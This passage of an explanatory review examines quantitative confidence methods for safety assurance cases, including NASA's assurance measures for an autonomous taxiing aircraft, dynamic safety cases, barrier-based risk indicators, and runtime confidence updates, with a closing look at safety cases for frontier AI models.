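Another technique, based on Dempster–Shafer theory, gave an argument about 21 hazards a sufficiency score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway added operating records showing that one hazard was occurring far more often than permitted, and the score fell only to 0.777. In a separate test, they made the proof about one hazard worthless, and the score was 0.765. When they then relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although neither the system nor what anyone knew about it had changed.

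Only two of the techniques had any empirical support, and the 2011 proposal was not one of them. The support for one was an experiment with 31 students. For the other, it was a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed, after a presentation, that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway also rejected the idea that the 2011 network could solve the problem of subjectivity in safety arguments, because the network takes its structure from the argument.

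Counterexamples do not show how often a technique goes wrong, and Graydon and Holloway accepted that an imperfect technique might still be better on average than the alternatives. They wanted proponents to test whether different analysts get similar numbers, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar numbers, and whether low scores are associated with accidents. These are fair demands. A critical part that fails too often is also not an unusual case, and a technique that handles it badly should not be used to decide whether an aircraft flies.

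In *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases*, Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina built a new model from formal definitions and reported that it gave the expected values in scenarios where earlier methods had not. This suggests that better mathematics can remove some of the counterexamples, though matching expectations is a weaker test than matching accident data. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) still describes GSN as generally lacking rules for computing confidence.

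Some practitioners who took part in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) complained that the methods were too subjective or that the extra work might affect schedules and budgets. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a whole case. The paper still uses a quantitative method, on the grounds that comparisons could be useful.

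### Measuring the system instead

In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) wrote that earlier methods, including their own from 2011, focused on the structure of the argument and were hard to validate because they relied on subjective data. Their criticism is similar to Graydon and Holloway's, which they did not cite. They proposed instead an assurance measure, which is a computed probability, or other quantified uncertainty, that a required property of the system holds. Engineers can compare such a probability with what the system does, at least in a simulator.

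Their test case was an unmanned aircraft that taxis autonomously. A camera on the wing points towards the nose. A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters estimates two errors from each image. Cross-track error is the sideways distance from the runway's centreline to the aircraft's nose wheel, and heading error is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe the system's function as keeping both errors within set bounds, and its safety objective as not running off the side of the runway. The 2020 paper sets the bound on cross-track error at 2 metres either side of the centreline. It has no separate assurance measure for heading, but uses the heading estimate to predict where the aircraft will go.

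### Checking the neural network

The group started with the network alone, in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023), first presented at a conference in 2019. The network had been trained on simulator images of a clear noon. They ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons and used 600 of these to train a second model, a Gaussian process, to predict the network's position error. For each image, the Gaussian process gives a bell curve of possible errors, which should widen when the image is unlike those in the Gaussian process's training data.

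On unseen images from the same conditions, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two. For a bell curve, the second figure should be about 95%, so errors beyond that range, which are the dangerous ones because they are large, were nearly twice as common as the model predicted.

The predicted uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and at 6 pm, as it should have. It also rose for about 350 consecutive images taken at noon in clear weather, and some of the actual errors for those images fell outside even the wider range. Asaadi and colleagues suspected that their 600 training images had missed part of that environment.

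### Computing the assurance measure

Even with accurate position estimates, the aircraft can still stray from the centreline. The 2020 paper therefore models the whole system over time. Its assurance measure is

Pr(|true cross-track error| < 2 m).

The true error is unknown during taxiing, so Asaadi and colleagues infer it with a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same small network at each moment and links each copy to the next. They divide the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within the 2-metre bounds. The model predicts the aircraft's current strip from its previous position and the neural network's previous estimates of both errors, using probabilities learned from simulated runs. It combines this prediction with the current image, which 280 decision trees convert into a probability for each strip. A monitor also checks whether the image is unlike the training data,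 because such an image is a poor guide to position. The assurance measure is the total probability of the seven inner strips.

The model can also predict two seconds ahead, in six equal steps. The group based this period on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre bound.

In one simulated run the measure was about 95%. If the probability of being outside the bound reaches 30%, the group treats the claim as false. The aircraft's software uses the measure to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping. The threshold can be as high as 30% because crossing the bound is only a warning, since the aircraft is still on the runway. The group chose the figure with its industrial partners, using engineering judgement to balance safety against stopping too often.

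### The 2020 results

The group built the model from about 37,000 simulator images, tested it in conditions not covered by those images, and compared it with the taxiing system's own position estimates. In the table, sensitivity is the share of situations inside the bound that each method classified correctly, and specificity is the same share for situations outside the bound. The first three rows are for one version of the neural network, and the last two are for a version trained on different data.

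| Test conditions | System: sensitivity | System: specificity | Model: sensitivity | Model: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for the method. Under an overcast sky at midday, the taxiing system detected only 1% of the situations in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline, while the model detected 99%. However, the model also raised false alarms in a fifth of the situations in which the aircraft was close enough. In the last row, the model missed a fifth of the violations, which is a lot for a safety monitor.

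The comparison somewhat favours the model, which raises the alarm at a 30% probability, while the system raises it only when its single best estimate reaches 2 metres. This difference could explain some of the gain in specificity, but not the results in the first three rows, where the model did better on both measures. The paper does not give the number of situations behind each rate, so the perfect scores may be based on few violations.

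### Which objections remain

Graydon and Holloway did not review this work, so the comparison with their objections is this report's own. The assurance measure avoids several of them. The model does not take its structure from the argument, so redrawing the GSN diagram cannot change the measure. It also does not average claims, so strong evidence for one claim cannot hide the failure of another. Most of its probabilities come from simulated runs instead of expert opinion, and there is a rule for acting on the result. Most importantly, the measure can be shown to be wrong, as it was in the last row of the table.

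The model's validity is still uncertain. Engineers chose the strips and decided which quantities influence which, and the tests covered only taxiing at constant speed in a simulator. Asaadi and colleagues were "cautiously optimistic" that the model represents the system reasonably well, but said their validation was not exhaustive.

Real operations may also differ from the data. The group had trouble getting enough useful data even from a simulator. A later talk, *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), showed the measure in use where the centreline disappeared at a runway intersection and where shadows fell across it. These demonstrations were useful, but nobody can list every strange scene in advance, and the monitor for unfamiliar images can miss some.

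The measure also needs assurance, because it is software that can command an aircraft to keep moving. The group left the reliability of that software to future work and suggested that the model was simple enough to suit inspection and formal verification. They also thought they could apply their own method to the software. That would produce a second measure, of confidence in the first, and at some point engineers would have to rely on ordinary testing and judgement.

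Finally, an assurance measure covers only the property someone chose to quantify. The 2020 paper leaves out obstacles on the runway, so the measure could be 95% while the aircraft was taxiing towards a parked truck.

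## Updating the case while the system operates

An assurance measure changes from second to second, but the assurance case it belongs to may be years old. Haddon-Cave complained that nobody updated military safety cases once they were finished. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney said people had criticized safety cases "unfairly" because of a perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it". He also said that a safety case had traditionally been "a static thing", so the perception had some basis. He argued that engineers should keep updating the case as they learn more about the hazards and how well the mitigations work.

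Keeping an assurance case up to date takes a lot of effort. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, warn that this work puts developers off or leads them to neglect the case, which then gives false confidence. In a talk, Lockheed Martin (2024) used the phrase "assurance rot" and said it wants continuous evaluation but cannot do it with today's assurance cases.

### The dynamic safety case

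Denney, Habli and Pai proposed a remedy in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Habli's slides in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, which are based on that paper, show a clean copy of some pages from a Boeing 757 handbook and a copy of the same pages annotated by pilots. The crew fly with the annotated copy, but a safety case would normally describe the clean one.

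The proposal has four principles. Continuity means addressing safety during operation as well as design. Proactivity means watching for the precursors of dangerous behaviour, not just for faults and failures. Computability means that it should be possible to calculate the current level of confidence from operating data. Updatability allows parts of the argument to remain unfinished, as long as the argument is well formed and the open tasks are visible.

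The work then cycles through four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. The survey drone's engineers might identify the assumption that satellite positioning works as well in service as in the tests. They would tie this doubt to a measurement, such as the number of seconds per flight without a position fix, and have the drone monitor it. If the figure crossed a threshold, they would lower their confidence in every claim that relied on the assumption. They would then respond by changing the drone, the argument or both.

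Software can carry out some of the responses, and Habli gives two sample rules. If air traffic becomes denser than the case assumed, the software removes the branch of the argument that depended on light traffic. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The software does not write a new argument under either rule, which seems wise.

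Habli also considers dangers that nobody foresaw. He argues that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually existed but was hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. The 2004 duct rupture on another Nimrod fits this description. But a monitor tracks only what somebody chose in the first step, so the rupture would have affected the Nimrod case only if an engineer had already linked duct failures to hazard H73.

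In a 2023 talk, Denney and colleagues contrasted this approach with the traditional, static assurance case, which justifies approving a system before it enters service. On the static view, an argument should not need frequent updates, because one that has to change after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. This is too strict when the world has changed. For example, an argument that assumed light traffic may have been valid while traffic was light. But the static view does guard against the worse habit of rewriting the argument whenever the data conflict with it.

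Denney and colleagues wanted to update the case during and between missions, and their plans included changes to the argument and the safety architecture. In AdvoCATE, an author can attach a condition to a piece of evidence, for example that a sensor signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. The software colours the evidence green, orange or red and passes the colours up the diagram. Under the stricter of two rules, one red subgoal turns the goal above it red, so averaging cannot hide a failed claim, as it could in the 2011 confidence network.

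### From measurements to risk

A red box shows an operator that part of the argument has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai address this problem in their 2024 paper on safety measurement. Their main concern is practical drift, in which real operations gradually depart from the approved level of risk, often without any visible accident. For example, suppose an airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner, so an operator lets the taxiing aircraft stray a little farther before a safeguard cuts in. Nothing bad happens, and the operator later relaxes another safeguard. Denney and Pai compare this to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is generally riskier, though not always unsafe.

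They want dynamic assurance, meaning continued, justified confidence during operation that risk stays at the approved level. Engineers start with measures, which are quantities they can observe directly, such as the aircraft's position. They use measures to calculate metrics, such as the number of times a barrier failed. A safety indicator adds a threshold and a period or number of operations, such as "no more than 2 failures in 10 taxi operations".

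Each indicator is linked to part of the safety case, which may be a claim or assumption in the argument, a requirement, a piece of evidence, or an event or barrier in the safety architecture behind the bow tie diagrams. The links to barriers are the most useful here because the safety architecture contains a risk model that combines the probability of each cause with barrier integrity, the probability that a barrier works when needed. If a barrier's record gets worse, engineers can update its integrity in the model and recalculate the probability of an accident.

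Monitoring individual barriers also means operators don't have to wait for accidents. Denney and Pai use a target of one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. An operator would need about three million operations without an overrun to show directly, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft met that target. Individual barriers fail far more often, so operators get useful data about them much sooner.

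The indicators and the argument must also match. Denney and Pai define a mapping F that extracts the indicators from an argument, and a mapping G that builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. The skeleton works backwards from the accident: the accident is acceptably unlikely because its causes are under control, and they are under control because the barriers work and the causes are no more frequent than stated. The consistency condition is

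F; G ≤ I and G; F = I,

where the semicolon means "followed by", I is the mapping that changes nothing, and ≤ compares arguments by how much they contain. If engineers extract the indicators from an argument and build a skeleton from them, the original argument must contain everything in that skeleton, though it may contain more reasoning. If they start from the indicators, build the skeleton and extract the indicators again, they must get back exactly the set they started with.

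This is a condition on structure. An argument and its indicators could satisfy it perfectly while one of the metrics counted the wrong thing.

### The taxiing example

Denney and Pai illustrate the method with the autonomous taxiing system described earlier. The aircraft is moving at 25 knots at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway. It might run off the side because the controller malfunctions or something obscures the centreline markings, and each cause has a probability of 0.05. A barrier called perception failover disengages the neural network when the aircraft has been out of position for a set distance or time. The last barrier is emergency braking, which is used when the aircraft has already gone too far from the centreline.

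Suppose perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests before the system entered service. Denney and Pai represent its integrity by a beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of successes and failures, so the starting point is Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 24/32 = 0.75. Each new success or failure adds one to the corresponding count.

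The operator now relaxes this barrier to clear the runway faster. The engineers still count failures against the original requirement, because some of them would not count as failures under the looser setting. They count four failures in ten taxi operations, so the distribution becomes Beta(24 + 6, 8 + 4) = Beta(30, 12), with a mean of 0.714. Denney and Pai reason that the markings must have been obscured all four times the barrier failed, so they also update the probability of obscured markings from Beta(10, 190) to Beta(14, 196).

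| | Approved baseline | Perception failover relaxed | Emergency braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean integrity of perception failover | 0.75 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Mean probability of obscured markings | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Probability of leaving the runway | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Risk ratio to baseline | 1 | 1.49 | 15 |

After the first change, the operator gets conflicting results. The indicator allows at most two failures in ten operations, so four is a breach. The risk of an overrun stays in the same category of the standard risk matrix, so Denney and Pai conclude that the change "may be acceptably safe". But the risk ratio (the new probability divided by the old one) has gone up by half. They suggest plotting this ratio over time, because a steady rise would be a sign of practical drift even if the category never changed.

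The operator then lets the aircraft stray farther from the centreline before the brakes come on, and the integrity of emergency braking falls to about 0.96. The probability of an overrun is now 15 times the baseline, which violates the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway. Under the decision rules in the 2023 talk, the operator should stop operations and reassess the risk. This early warning would be valuable, and checking the argument's structure alone could not provide it.

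### Checking the example

Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The barrier is counted as succeeding six times, once for each operation in which it did not fail. But its integrity is the probability that it works when needed, and the update for obscured markings assumes that they were obscured only four times. If the markings were clear in the other six operations, the barrier was not needed and could not have succeeded.

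The counts can be made consistent in two ways. If all ten operations called on the barrier, its integrity is still 0.714, but the mean probability of obscured markings should be 20/210, or 0.095, instead of 0.067. If only four did, 0.067 is correct, but the barrier failed every time, so its integrity should be 24/36, or 0.667. Denney and Pai do not give the formula for their risk model, but if it multiplies the probabilities along each path, the risk ratio would be about 2.1 with ten demands and about 1.7 with four, so 1.49 would be too low in both cases.

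The approved baseline also exceeds the example's own limit. Denney and Pai suppose that a tenth of taxi operations take place in these conditions, and convert the general target of one overrun in a million into a limit of one in 100,000 for this scenario, but the baseline is 1.6 in 100,000. Even the limit is generous, because 100,000 of every million taxi operations would be in these conditions, and a single overrun among them would use up the allowance for the whole million.

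The indicator also varies a lot by chance. Denney and Pai base its threshold on an integrity of at least 0.825, one standard deviation above the mean, although they accept eight successes in ten, which is only 0.8. A barrier that worked exactly as approved, with an integrity of 0.75, would fail three or more times in ten operations about 47% of the time, and four or more times about 22% of the time. The operator in the example would have good reason to investigate, but ten operations are too few to show that the barrier has got worse.

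Over a longer period the method could have the opposite fault and respond too slowly, because the update pools tests of the original barrier with operations of the relaxed one. With ten times as many flight tests and the same success rate, the same four failures would lower the mean only from 0.75 to 0.745. The more thoroughly a system had been tested, the more slowly the estimate would reflect a change to it. Denney and Pai acknowledge that their statistical model may suit only the early data and that engineers would have to recheck its preconditions.

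They offer the figures as illustrations, and the errors do not undermine the idea of putting barrier data through a risk model. But there are no results from a real operation to rely on instead, and the mistake about demands would be easy to repeat in practice. To avoid it, engineers would need to record every occasion on which a barrier should have acted, including those when nothing went wrong.

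Denney and Pai state several other limits. Their prototype uses only the mean of each beta distribution, so it discards the uncertainty that the distribution is meant to capture. They accept that people may doubt any probability calculated for very rare events. They see the risk ratio as a step towards avoiding this problem because it compares two estimates from the same model. The example covers one scenario, while a real safety architecture combines many. Their consistency condition excludes changes to the architecture itself, such as replacing a barrier. The AdvoCATE implementation is preliminary. It can import live data, calculate indicators and show them in green or red, but Denney and Pai left to future work the question of which safeguards an operator can safely relax.

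They do not seem to have published a later joint paper on the framework. NASA's System-Wide Safety project, which supported the framework, held a closeout meeting in April 2025 for its work on assuring autonomous systems. At that meeting, Brat (2025) presented the tools the Ames group had built, under the title *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*.

### Tests on a rover and in simulated traffic

Some of Denney and Pai's colleagues at Ames have tried the monitoring part on hardware. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues worked on Troupe, a project to build a fleet of rovers that map their surroundings together. They used AdvoCATE to model the hazard that a rover's estimate of its own position is wrong. A filter smooths the noisy position signal, and further controls are meant to catch large errors before they reach the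 filter. The team initially estimated that these controls would catch 99% of those errors.

They wrote the requirements in a restricted form of English that software can translate into logic, then generated monitoring programs from the logic. One requirement was that the quality of the position signal had to recover within a second of becoming critical. For the test, they kept one rover motionless on a table for a minute, then moved it around, including off the table and back. One monitor counted violations that coincided with impossible jumps in position and speed. The requirement on signal quality held except during startup.

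The monitors sent their results to the ground control screens, but not to the safety case. Sljivo and colleagues left the connection back to AdvoCATE for future work, so the test did not revise the 99% estimate or any claim based on it. The test showed that engineers can start from a hazard in a bow tie diagram and build a working monitor. A dynamic safety case requires this step, which is probably easier than using the monitor's results to update the case.

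A team at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich has worked on the other half, which is how a monitor's results should change confidence in a claim. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, wanted a violation to have an immediate effect, however much good evidence had come before it. They used subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for the claim and s against it, these are

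b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then added some uncertainty by hand, because they might not know enough about the quality of the test data. During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and records a violation for any frame in which the network misses at least half the cones within range.

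After each set of ten frames, the method forms an opinion from the results and merges it with the existing opinion about the claim, which reduces uncertainty. If there were violations, it then moves some of the belief into disbelief. If the method instead simply added the frames to the test results as successes and failures, two violations in ten frames would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%.

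Herd and Heinemann ran the method in a driving simulator. When the network misjudged several cones, probably because some of them hid others, belief in the claim dropped at once and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations, and much of the uncertainty remained in a short night-time scenario because there were few observations. The runs show that the rule behaves as they designed it to, but not that the size of the penalty is right.

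The monitor has a weakness similar to the one in the taxiing example. A frame with no cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the network's ability to detect cones. A frame in which the network misses four cones out of ten also counts as a success, although the original claim rested on a detection rate above 95%. The monitor also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone, information that a car on a real road would not have. Herd and Heinemann regard their method, which gives confidence in particular claims, as complementary to Denney and Pai's, which estimates the risk of the whole system. The two methods could work together, but both would need better rules for what counts as a success.

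Diemert (2026) writes in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* that engineers increasingly treat assurance cases as models for making decisions throughout a system's life. But in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), who applied the idea to robots that work alongside people, found that practical applications "remain scarce".

Researchers have also begun to propose dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a company using another firm's model may not be told when it changes. Evidence about the old version may then be of little use in assessing the new one. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates that link claims to live metrics, so that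 developers can trace which claims and evidence need renewing after a change.

The need to update the case is more obvious for an AI system than for an aircraft, but the measurements are harder. It is easy to agree that an aircraft has left the runway. Lee and colleagues note that evaluators of AI systems often have no settled right answer to compare the output with, and may have to rely on expert consensus or compare the system with whatever it replaced. An indicator such as "at most 2 failures in 10" is of little use until people agree on what counts as a failure.
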